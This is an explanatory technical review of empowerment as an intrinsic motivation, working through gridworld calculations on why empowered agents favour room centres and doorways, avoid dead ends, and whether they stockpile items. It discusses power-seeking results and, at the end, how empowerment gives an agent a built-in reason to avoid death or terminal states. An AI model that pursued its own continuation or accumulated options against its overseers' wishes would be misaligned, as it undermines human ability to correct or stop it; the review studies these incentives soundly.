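# What empowerment-driven agents do in gridworlds and simple control tasks, and whether they ever stockpile

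## What empowerment measures and how an agent acts on it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it will sense a little later. It is zero where the agent's actions make no difference that it can detect, and high where the agent can reach many distinguishable futures. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as an all-purpose utility that scores situations without needing a task or reward. They summed up how an agent should act on it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

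Researchers have since used the measure as the only goal for agents in gridworlds (simulated floors of square cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time) and in simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. These agents end up in the middle of rooms, beside movable boxes, or holding a key. The founding papers motivate the idea with the examples of money in a bank account and sugar around a bacterium, but whether such an agent would also stockpile things depends on details of the definition.

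### From actions to sensor

Empowerment starts from the perception-action loop. At each time step, the agent's sensor takes a reading, the agent picks an action based on it, and that action and the current state of everything else together produce the next state of the world, which the sensor then reads. Empowerment concerns what the agent could do in this loop, regardless of what it usually does, so Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, disconnect the choice of action from the sensor. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the empty shell that remains.

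The link from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings is a communication channel in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. The input is a sequence of n actions, the output is the sensor reading n steps later, and the world in between may add noise.

Two quantities describe such a channel. The first, mutual information I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the reading S gives about the agent's action A. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty left once the action is known. Suppose the agent operates a lever with two positions, uses both equally often, and reads a lamp. If the lamp always follows the lever, the mutual information is one bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the lamp flickers at random, it is zero.

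But mutual information also depends on the sender's habits, since an agent that never touches the lever transmits nothing however good the lamp is. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the mutual information under the best possible choice of how often to send each signal, and so it belongs to the channel alone. Empowerment is this capacity:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading at the end, and p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over the sequences the agent could choose. In nearly all the experiments, researchers compute empowerment separately for each possible starting state, which gives a map of empowerment over the world.

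Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably produce and tell apart, not on how many actions it has. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while one that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from.

### Counting cells on an open grid

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the outcome count, the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the derivation. The action sequence fully determines the sensor reading, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information is H(S). This entropy is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by picking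 one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. With N outcomes, the maximum is log₂ N.

The standard example is an infinite grid without walls. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stand still, and its sensor gives its position. After n steps it can be in any cell up to n moves away. There are 4k cells at distance k, so including the starting cell it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits, and in five steps 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits.

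A short calculation, made for this text, shows what the maximisation adds. Two steps allow 25 action sequences for the 13 cells. An agent that picked both actions at random would return to its starting cell one time in five and reach each far corner of the diamond one time in 25. Its final position would then carry 3.54 bits about its actions. Choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely raises this to the maximum, 3.70 bits. At five steps, 3,125 sequences lead to only 61 cells, and the duplicates add nothing to empowerment.

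The logarithm also makes empowerment grow slowly. An agent on the open grid can reach 20,201 cells in a hundred steps, but its empowerment is only 14.3 bits. Every cell of an endless floor has the same empowerment, so an agent that follows empowerment has no reason to go anywhere. All the behaviour in the later examples comes from something that breaks this uniformity, such as a wall, a box, a predator or a door.

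### When outcomes are uncertain

With noise, one action sequence can lead to several readings, and different sequences can lead to some of the same readings, so counting no longer works. The usual tool is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a 1970s procedure for finding the capacity of any discrete channel. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then computes how far each sequence's distribution of readings is from the average distribution over all sequences, and shifts probability toward the sequences with more distinctive readings. It repeats these steps until the capacity estimate stops changing.

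*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) includes an example with three options. The first always leads to one state, and the second and third both always lead to another. Choosing each option with probability one third gives 0.92 bits of mutual information between the option and the final state. The first option makes its outcome 3 times as likely as it is on average, and each of the other two makes its outcome 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying each option's probability by this factor and rescaling gives one half, one quarter and one quarter. Repeating the step leaves these probabilities unchanged. The capacity is one bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

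*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment in noisy worlds as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. In the paper's taxi world, a 5 × 5 grid where one move in five goes in a random direction, three-step empowerment ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which corresponds to about 5 to 16 outcomes that the taxi can reliably tell apart.

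The method requires a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the algorithm has to run again for each starting state. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that exact computation is infeasible in large, high-dimensional worlds. Most exact results therefore come from small worlds.

### Horizon, sensor and planner

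The formula leaves three things open, and two experimenters who fill them in differently can get opposite behaviour from the same world.

The horizon, n, is the number of steps ahead over which empowerment is calculated. Anything the agent's actions cannot reach within n steps has no influence on the value. Salge and colleagues observe that with a horizon of one, an agent in a small locked room whose walls are a step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. A very long horizon also removes the differences between positions. In a 10 × 10 maze, an agent with a hundred steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent finds no structure in the world to act on.

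*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) objects that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. It also constructs cases where two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though one gives the agent more control over the path that follows. The first objection seems right, at least for the gridworld experiments. The definition doesn't specify the horizon n, and adding a single step can be enough for a box or a key to affect the agent's empowerment.

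The sensor matters just as much, because it determines which outcomes count as different. In the companion paper *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor registers only which page is open, but different results if it also registers the feel of the moving hand. A sensor can register too much as well as too little. If it kept a record of every past action, all 3,125 five-step sequences would end in different readings, and every state would score 11.61 bits whatever the world looked like.

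In a study of whether agents collect things, the first choice to check is which variables empowerment is computed over. Ji and colleagues train agents in Crafter, a survival game on a grid with resources, tools and enemies, and compute empowerment over the agent's inventory only. They sensibly leave out health, hunger and thirst because the agent would have gained empowerment from precise control over those values, including the ability to make itself less healthy. The agent still sees the rest of the game when it chooses its moves, but whatever it gathers is partly a result of the designers' decision to compute empowerment over items.

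The last component is the planner, a separate procedure that turns a map of empowerment values into movement. Salge and colleagues state that an empowerment-driven agent does not act on the distribution p(aⁿ) that achieves the maximum, but on a different one. The founding papers do describe the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow, but for the purpose of getting the most information into its sensor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also treats it as a way to score a state. An agent on the open grid therefore uses the figure of 61 to compare its current position with others it could move to, rather than wandering evenly over its 61 cells.

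The simplest planner is greedy and takes the action that leads to the next state with the highest empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses a method that looks further ahead, such as Q-learning, with empowerment as the reward. The agent learns from experience what each action is worth over time.

A greedy agent will not cross three low-empowerment cells to reach a high-empowerment one, but an agent that adds up its future empowerment can, if the gain on the far side outweighs the loss on the way. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) stresses, the empowerment calculation treats each state as an independent problem, using no information from neighbouring states, and only the planner connects them.

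### Acting blind and acting with eyes open

The formula above is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and looks at its sensor only at the end. In a closed-loop version, it can respond to what it senses along the way. In a deterministic world with a known starting point, the agent can reach the same endpoints in both versions because nothing unexpected happens, so the five-step figure on the open grid is 61 cells either way. Salge and colleagues expected little difference in most other scenarios too, and nearly all the early work is open-loop.

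Gregor and colleagues built a gridworld in which the difference is drastic. A narrow, safe corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right moves are valid on one colour, and only up and down moves on the other. Any wrong move drops the agent into a trap from which it rarely escapes. Valid moves also sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe where it is soon loses track of which colour it is on.

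In exact open-loop calculations for horizons of one to six steps, empowerment inside the square is low and falls further as the horizon grows, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looks before each step can cross the square safely. Its closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps, so an agent guided by the closed-loop version would go into the square.

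Their tests with ordinary noise, in which the world pushes the agent in a random direction after each step, support the same conclusion. On an open 6 × 6 grid with six steps, an agent that acted without looking could reliably reach about 2.7 different states, while one that looked could reach about 5.8. In a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms, with 25 steps, the figures were 4.7 and 45.9. These figures come from learned behaviour, so they only estimate what was possible, but imperfect training is unlikely to explain the nearly tenfold gap in the four-room grid.

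The closed-loop case needs somewhat different mathematics because later actions depend on earlier readings. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the framework with directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later readings and excludes the influence of readings on later actions. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), this version also counts every reading along the way, while the original counts only the last. On the open grid, every action sequence produces a different trail of positions, so five steps give 11.61 bits if the whole trail counts and 5.93 if only the endpoint does. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same kind of loop and count the same readings.

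### Having control and using it

Empowerment in the original sense is potential empowerment, the control an agent could exert from where it is. Effective empowerment is the control that a given set of behaviours does exert. Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2010. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that maximises potential empowerment takes the agent to the top and keeps it there, where every route down is still open. Policies trained for effective empowerment take the agent down the hill in different directions.

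Effective and potential empowerment are both the mutual information between a skill (a label for one way of behaving, which may include reacting to what happens) and the state the agent later reaches. Effective empowerment is its value in a given state for the skills the agent has. Potential empowerment is the maximum over all the skills the agent could have, so it depends only on the state and on what the world and the agent's body allow there. Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central under a formal definition.

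A learning agent cannot search all possible skills, so in practice it estimates potential empowerment from the skills it has learned. Ji and colleagues train one policy to learn as many distinguishable skills as it can, which gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the state where those skills begin. They train a second policy to move towards states where this bound is high. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar lower bound, computed from the agent's current behaviour, "on-policy empowerment". An agent of this kind goes where it already knows how to do many things, and it can overlook a tool it has not learned to use.

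Under the potential version, an agent gains empowerment as soon as it picks up an object, even if it never uses it. Holding an unused object is therefore not evidence of hoarding, because the measure rewards having options, whether or not the agent uses them.

### Four grades of behaviour

Words like "gathering" and "resource-seeking" cover behavior as different as standing in a doorway and filling a warehouse, so the following sections sort their examples into four grades. The grades were devised for this report, and the researchers who ran the experiments do not use them.

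| Grade | What the agent does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Positional option-keeping | Prefers a place or posture because many states can be reached from it | The agent has changed only its own position. It holds nothing and has shifted nothing |
| Moving objects without keeping them | Pushes, places or removes things, or stays close enough to do so | The agent treats an object as something to act on, and does not carry it as a possession |
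| Item collection | Picks an object up and keeps it | In the same place, empowerment is higher with the object in hand than without it, and the agent takes it for that reason |
| Stockpiling | Gathers more of what it already has | An agent that holds at least one unit seeks a further unit because of the quantity |

The last test is deliberately strict. When an agent that holds one key picks up a second, the behaviour counts as stockpiling only if the keys are interchangeable and the agent takes the second because two are worth more to it than one. If the second key fits a different lock, taking it counts as item collection, since the two keys do different things. If the agent picks it up while trying out actions at random, or because a programmer added a reward for picking things up, empowerment did not cause the behaviour.

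The empowerment formula has no term for how much of a resource the agent holds. An extra unit can raise empowerment only by letting the agent reach more sensor states. For example, a second key can do this if each key breaks after one use and there are two doors to open. It can also do this if the sensor shows how many keys the agent holds, because the agent can then produce a count that it couldn't produce with one key.

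## Why empowered agents move to central cells and doorways

In an empty room, cells differ only in their position relative to the walls. Suppose, as an example made for this text, that an agent in a 5 × 5 room can step in four directions or stand still, and senses only its own position. Within two steps, it can reach 6 cells from a corner, 9 from the middle of an edge and 13 from the centre, so its two-step empowerment is 2.58, 3.17 and 3.70 bits respectively. The centre has the same empowerment as a cell in an unbounded grid, because no wall blocks the agent within two steps.

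These differences are enough to guide a greedy agent. From a corner, it steps to a cell with 8 cells in reach, then to cells with 11, 12 and 13. These four moves take it to the centre, where it stays because every neighbouring cell scores lower.

The strength of the preference for the centre depends on the horizon. At one step, the agent can reach 5 cells from any of the nine cells that don't touch a wall, so it has no reason to prefer the exact centre. At four steps, it can reach the whole room from the centre but only 15 cells from a corner. At six steps, it can reach the whole room from 13 of the 25 cells, and at seven from every cell except the four corners, which each leave one cell out of reach. At eight steps, it can reach the whole room from anywhere, so every cell scores log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits and the agent has no preference.

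### Mazes and average distance

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze at four horizons. The sensor again gave only the agent's position, so each value converts into a number of reachable cells.

| Horizon (steps) | Lowest empowerment (bits) | Highest empowerment (bits) | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
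| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

The gap in empowerment between the best and worst cells grows from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.12 bits at two, then shrinks to 2.06 bits at five steps and 1.91 at ten. The experiment mapped empowerment without running an agent in the maze, so it shows which cells an empowered agent would prefer, but not whether a given planner would reach them.

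Klyubin and colleagues also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average shortest distance to all other cells, which ranged from about 6 to about 16 steps. The two were roughly anti-correlated, so cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. This is surprising because ten-step empowerment depends only on the maze within ten steps of a cell, while average distance depends on the whole maze.

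Average distance and empowerment are related because both depend on how many cells an agent can reach. The total distance from a cell to all the others equals the number of cells still out of reach after zero steps, plus the number still out of reach after one step, and so on until none are left. From the centre of the 5 × 5 room, these numbers are 24, 20, 12, 4 and 0, which add up to 60, an average of 2.5 steps per cell. From a corner, the total is 100 and the average is 4.17. Average distance therefore depends on the agent's reach at every horizon, while empowerment is the logarithm of its reach at one. The two measures agree when cells with a wide reach at the chosen horizon also have a wide reach at the others.

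Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the connection on much larger worlds. They treated each world as a graph, with a node for every state and a link for every action that leads from one state to another. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a standard measure in network analysis, which in their version is one divided by a node's average distance to all other nodes. In the 5 × 5 room it would be 0.40 for the centre and 0.24 for a corner.

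One of their worlds was a gridworld with a pushable box, which they turned into a graph of 419,121 states. The other was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes in which a few nodes have many links and most have few. They grew this network from three nodes, attaching each new node to three existing ones and favouring those that already had many links. In both worlds, empowerment correlated strongly with closeness centrality. Among the most central nodes of the network, even two-step empowerment followed centrality closely, and three-step empowerment followed it more closely.

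The correlation between empowerment and closeness centrality broke down in opposite ways in the two worlds. In the gridworld, empowerment was the same in every cell too far from the box to reach it within the horizon, although closeness centrality kept changing with distance. In the network, a few steps lead almost anywhere, so a long horizon gave nearly all nodes the same empowerment, and the correlation weakened among the most central ones.

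Salge and colleagues object more generally that a world can change completely just beyond the agent's horizon. Suppose a small room has a door to a huge hall. An agent whose horizon doesn't extend to the door will settle in the middle of the small room, though it would have far more options in the hall. They suspect that the correlation needs a world with much the same structure throughout, and they knew of no full or partial characterisation of the worlds where it holds. Grids and artificially grown networks are both quite uniform, so the two positive results are weak evidence about irregular worlds.

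### When every cell scores the same

The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" arises from a flat landscape, in which every state has the same empowerment. The landscape is flat when every state reaches the same limit on channel capacity, and there are two such limits. Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, because the agent can send at most one distinct message per sequence. It also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sensor states, because the sensor cannot distinguish more messages than it has states.

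A long horizon leads to the second limit, which every cell of the 5 × 5 room reaches at eight steps.

If the agent's sensor recorded every past action, a corner of the room would have the same empowerment as the centre. With two steps, and so 25 action sequences, both would score 4.64 bits, even though the agent can reach fewer than half as many cells from the corner.

But empowerment can still differ between cells when the sensor is detailed. Suppose the sensor records the cells the agent passed through instead of the actions it chose. In a corner, walking into a wall then looks the same as standing still, so the 25 sequences leave only 11 distinct trails, compared with 25 from the centre. Extra detail evens out empowerment only when it records differences that the agent can produce regardless of its surroundings.

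When every cell has the same empowerment, a greedy agent's movements depend on its tie-breaking rule. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it only if the agent can't detect any differences in empowerment. This would avoid such ties, but the agent can stop lengthening the horizon too early. In the 5 × 5 room, a one-step horizon already separates the cells along the walls from the interior, so the agent would never lengthen it and would settle in any of the nine inner cells.

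### Empowerment as a radius

Closeness centrality needs a graph with countable states and fixed distances between them. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues look for a definition of centrality that also covers noisy and continuous worlds. Their version of potential empowerment is computed over skills instead of fixed action sequences, and its horizon is random. After each step the agent continues with probability γ, the discount factor, and otherwise stops. Only the state where it stops counts. With γ = 0.95, it takes 19 steps on average.

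Each skill z then gives a probability for every state in which the agent might stop. This distribution is the skill's occupancy:

p(s₊ | s₀, z) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × p(sₜ = s₊ | s₀, z)

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₊ is the state where the agent stops, and P(s₀) is the set of all occupancies the agent could produce from s₀.

To measure how far apart two occupancies are, Ji and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. D(p‖q) is the average, over states drawn from p, of log p(s) − log q(s). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p favours states that q makes unlikely. Their theorem is:

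E(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q)

Potential empowerment equals the radius of the set of reachable occupancies. This radius is the divergence from a central distribution q to the occupancy furthest from it, where q is the distribution that makes that largest divergence as small as possible. At the optimum, q is the average of the occupancies of the agent's skills, and the occupancy of every skill the agent uses is exactly one radius away from q.

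The outcome count is a special case of the radius. With a fixed horizon of two steps, an agent at the centre of the 5 × 5 room can end in any of 13 cells. The best q gives each cell a probability of 1/13. Each action sequence leads with certainty to one of these cells, so its divergence from q is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. The radius is therefore 3.70 bits, the same as before.

The theorem applies to every state, including corners, because every state has a set of reachable occupancies and that set has a radius. A state is central in this sense when the radius is large, and whether it is also in the middle of the room depends on the world. For example, in a small grid where a key opened closed-off cells, Ji and colleagues found that the most empowered state was being in the middle of the grid with the key in hand.

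They checked the connection in an open room, using a 5 × 5 grid without noise and γ = 0.95. They could not list every way of behaving, so for each starting cell they drew 500 random reward functions and computed the best occupancy for each. Running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on these occupancies gave a lower bound on empowerment, because the sample may miss some occupancies. The centre scored high, and skills that started there covered the whole grid. They then trained an agent with empowerment as the reward, using 200,000 iterations of Q-learning, and it moved to the centre.

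Discounting keeps some of the preference for central cells that a fixed horizon of eight or more steps erases, because the agent stops at a random time. Although 19 steps is more than enough to cross the room, an agent that tries to reach a far corner and wait there may stop before it arrives. It arrives in time with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81 from the centre, four steps away, but only 0.95⁸ = 0.66 from the opposite corner, eight steps away. The centre therefore gives more reliable control over where the agent ends up, although the differences become small as γ approaches 1.

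### Why a doorway can beat the middle of a room

Two 5 × 5 rooms sit side by side, separated by a wall one cell thick with a single doorway in the middle. An agent in the doorway has fewer immediate moves than one in the middle of a room, but it can step into either room. These counts, also made for this report, show how the position with more empowerment depends on the horizon.

| Horizon (steps) | Cells in reach from the centre of one room | Cells in reach from the doorway |
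|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 |
| 5 | 30 | 39 |
| 7 | 40 | 51 |
| 14 | 51 | 51 |

With a horizon of three steps or fewer, the agent's empowerment is higher in the middle of a room than in the doorway. From four steps it is higher in the doorway, because an agent at the centre can already reach every cell in its own room and can only reach more by going through the door. At seven steps an agent in the doorway can reach all 51 cells, and at fourteen empowerment is the same in every cell.

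The doorway is a gateway, a place that gives access to states the agent cannot otherwise reach. Jung and colleagues had suggested that empowerment might identify gateways but had not tested the idea, as Ji and colleagues note. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment maps for two 8 × 8 grids divided by a wall, one with an opening in the middle and the other at the corner.

They used discounts of 0.5 and 0.95. At 0.5, the agent takes only one step on average, and half the time it stops before moving at all. With the opening at the corner, the most empowered cells were in the middle of each side at 0.5 and at the opening at 0.95, as in the two-room example. With the opening in the middle of the grid, the doorway scored high at both discounts. Doorways can therefore score high even with a short horizon, depending on the layout around the opening.

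Ji and colleagues explain the pull of doorways with a lemma about hitting times. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts to stop in a particular state s₊. Each attempt starts from s₀ and runs one skill until the random stopping time. Let H be the number of attempts it needs. Then:

E(s₀) = max over skills of the average of [log E[H(s₀→s₊)] − log E[H(s₀→s₊ | z)]]

Inside the brackets, E[H] is the expected number of attempts. The agent draws a new skill at random for each attempt in the first term and uses skill z every time in the second. The average runs over the skills and the states where they stop. Empowerment is thus how much committing to one skill reduces the logarithm of the number of attempts.

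The proof uses the fact that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. The difference between the two logarithms is therefore log p(s₊ | s₀, z) − log p(s₊ | s₀), whose average is the mutual information between skill and stopping state. In the two-step example with 13 cells, an agent that picks sequences at random needs 13 attempts on average to reach a given cell, while one that commits to the right sequence needs one, so the logarithm of the expected number of attempts again falls by log₂ 13.

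Commitment matters a great deal in a doorway, because an agent that hasn't settled on a side will often end up in the wrong room. This illustrates the effect, but the lemma holds for every state, so it doesn't prove that doorways have higher empowerment than room centres. The evidence for that comes from the maps and from counts like those in the table.

The lemma counts attempts rather than steps. In a second version, the agent draws a new skill wherever the last one stopped instead of returning to its starting point. Empowerment is now the control that the first skill has over the whole journey, and it equals the average reduction in temporal distance, a measure of travel time that also works in continuous worlds. On the same 8 × 8 grids, this version gave a closely matching map, with high values at the openings.

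### Whether a central position prepares an agent for later tasks

An agent in the middle of a room is well placed for a task that might come up anywhere. In a version of this idea that Salge and colleagues call the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", maximising empowerment without any task in view produces behaviour that helps with many different goals. They note that this fails when the goal state has low empowerment, because an empowerment-driven agent will not seek it out. If the goal is in a corner of the 5 × 5 room, the agent waits at the centre, four steps away, until something else gives it a reason to go.

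Ji and colleagues prove a limited form of the hypothesis for worlds with a finite number of states. In their setup, an agent first acquires a set of skills and then receives a random reward function. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve around zero, with the same spread everywhere when all states have equal weight. The agent picks the skill that earns the most. If the skills carry I nats of information about where the agent stops, the average reward of the best skill is at least

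I ÷ (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

which is roughly half of I. Without a choice of skills, the average would be zero. The bound is most informative when the agent has strong control over a small number of outcomes, and it becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows.

Even in finite worlds, the bound doesn't guarantee that the more empowered of two states is the better preparation. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. The first has two perfectly reliable skills, each leading to its own end state. The second has three less reliable skills, each of which reaches its intended end state with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. Their numbers imply 1 bit of empowerment for the first state and 0.57 for the second. But under their scaling of rewards, the best skill earns 0.80 on average from the first state and 0.95 from the second. An agent that maximised empowerment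 would choose the first state, the worse preparation, because reliability adds more to empowerment here than a third option does.

Continuous worlds cause a more serious problem. An agent might have a thousand skills that all end within a millimetre of each other. If its sensor could distinguish the end points, its empowerment would be high, and could grow without limit as skills were added. Yet in any task whose reward changes smoothly with position, all these skills would earn almost the same reward. Ji and colleagues prove that the difference in reward can be made arbitrarily small while empowerment becomes infinite.

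The bound also assumes that rewards treat all states alike, which is seldom true of real tasks. An agent that can choose reliably among many end states has high empowerment, but it gains nothing from the choice if every task it might receive rewards those states equally. Ji and colleagues show that for any amount of empowerment, there is a world and a family of rewards for which this gain is zero.

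The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures that the number of states an agent can reach sets a lower limit on its POWER, the reward an optimal agent can expect from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. This is because the agent can at least go to the best state within reach. If the reward in each cell were a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the 13 cells within two steps of the centre would have an average reward of 0.93, only slightly more than the 0.86 for the best of the 6 cells within two steps of a corner. The thesis also argues that empowerment misses important information about an agent's control beyond its immediate surroundings. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that this might be fixed by measuring the agent's control over whole paths through the world instead of over single end states.

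Together, these results moderately support the idea that a central position is useful. In a small world where a task could come up anywhere, an agent that waits in the middle is reasonably well placed. But its empowerment becomes a less reliable measure of how well prepared it is as the likely tasks favour particular states more, or as its sensor makes finer distinctions.

### Staying where the options are

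Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, ran a greedy agent with a five-step horizon in a gridworld of four connected rooms. The agent was highly likely to stay in the middle of a room. It had started there, so staying is weak evidence of a preference, but it also kept returning after trips to refill its energy. It visited only a small part of the grid. The other rooms stayed within reach, or nearly so, and the agent had no reason to enter them.

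An agent that moves to a central cell or a doorway keeps its options open through its position alone, because the empty rooms, mazes and walled grids contain nothing to collect.

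## Avoiding dead ends, predators and noisy ground

An agent that seeks out places where it has many options also avoids places where it would run out of them. Salge and colleagues describe this as a built-in incentive against getting stuck, since an agent with no options has no empowerment. The incentive works better against some kinds of trap than others, and it can also keep an agent away from safe places.

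### Counting cells in a corridor

In another example made up for this text, an agent is in a corridor one cell wide. It can step along the corridor or stand still, senses only its own position, and looks two steps ahead.

| Position | Cells in reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed end | 3 | 1.58 |
| One step from the closed end | 4 | 2.00 |
| Middle of the corridor | 5 | 2.32 |
| T-junction | 7 | 2.81 |
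| Crossing | 9 | 3.17 |

With a horizon of n steps, an agent in the middle of a long corridor can reach 2n + 1 cells. The closed end lowers this number only when the agent is fewer than n steps away. So an agent with a two-step horizon can move down a twenty-cell corridor with no reason to turn back until it is two steps from the end. A greedy agent goes no further because the next cell would reduce its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.00.

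With a ten-step horizon, the agent would turn back ten steps from the end. But a longer horizon doesn't make the closed end look much worse. Empowerment there is 0.74 bits lower than in the middle of the corridor with a two-step horizon and 0.93 bits lower with a ten-step horizon. The gap can never reach one bit, because the agent can still reach more than half as many cells from the closed end as from the middle. This small penalty is reasonable for a trap that the agent can walk out of. If something is following it down the corridor, though, an agent with a two-step horizon would detect the dead end too late.

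An agent can also mistake a way through for a dead end. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a bridge that leads to many states, but only if the agent's first actions are exactly right. Suppose the far side is six steps away and the horizon is also six. Only one of the 15,625 possible action sequences gets the agent across. Checking every sequence would find it but is slow, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, test a random sample instead. By their formula, an outcome that a random sequence produces with probability p appears at least once in m samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With 1,000 samples, the agent would have a 6% chance of finding the way across.

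### A goal that looks like a dead end

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, mapped a 16 × 16 grid with corners and dead ends. Their agent could move to any of the eight surrounding cells or stay where it was. They added up one-step empowerment over the agent's whole future rather than up to a fixed horizon, multiplying the contribution from t steps ahead by γᵗ. This answers the objection in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed horizon doesn't account for how much the agent discounts the future.

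Their formula also has room for an ordinary reward:

V(s) = max over policies of the average of Σ γᵗ × [α × reward + β × log(p(a|s′, s) ÷ π(a|s))]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in cell s, and p(a|s′, s) is the probability that it took a, given that it arrived in s′. The average logarithm of their ratio is the mutual information between one action and the next cell. The weights α and β set how much reward and empowerment count in the agent's objective.

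When β is 1, α is 0 and moves never fail, the formula reduces to

V(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(γV(s′))

where the sum runs over the cells that the agent can reach in one step. With γ = 0, this is just the logarithm of the number of those cells: 3.17 bits in the open (9 cells), 2.58 beside a wall (6 cells) and 2.00 in a corner (4 cells). With a higher γ, the value of each cell also depends on the values of its neighbours, and through them on the cells beyond. A closed end therefore lowers the value of every cell in a corridor, by less and less with distance, whereas a fixed horizon cuts the effect off abruptly.

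In the main experiment, γ was 0.95, moves never failed, and a goal in the lower left gave a reward of 2. With empowerment alone, the highest values were in the upper right, where the agent could reach many other cells, and the lowest were near corners and dead ends. Leibfried and colleagues then raised α and lowered β in stages. With reward alone, the highest values were next to the goal and the lowest were far from it.

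A second 16 × 16 grid had an upper and a lower room joined by a door. The agent reached the cell it intended only 20% of the time. It landed one cell off horizontally 30% of the time, vertically 30% and diagonally 20%. With empowerment alone, values were high in the middle of each room and at the door, and low near walls, in corners and in a dead end at the bottom right.

The goal had a low value too, because reaching it ended the episode and left the agent with nothing more to control. For an agent that maximised reward, the same cell was the best place in the grid, because reaching it gave a reward of 1 and every step on the way gave a penalty of 1. Empowerment and reward can therefore conflict. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that such a conflict is why adding empowerment helped simulated robots learn some tasks but not others.

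The two maps don't isolate the effect of noise, because γ also differed. It was only 0.6 in the second grid, so the weights on all future steps add up to 2.5 instead of 20. This would make the agent pay more attention to nearby walls even if its moves never failed.

### Death as the extreme dead end

An agent at the closed end of a corridor can still turn round, but a dead agent can't. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) explains that every action taken from a terminal state leads to the same state, so the agent's empowerment there is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive even if nobody has programmed a penalty for dying. Running out of fuel can also reduce empowerment to zero if it leaves the agent unable to move.

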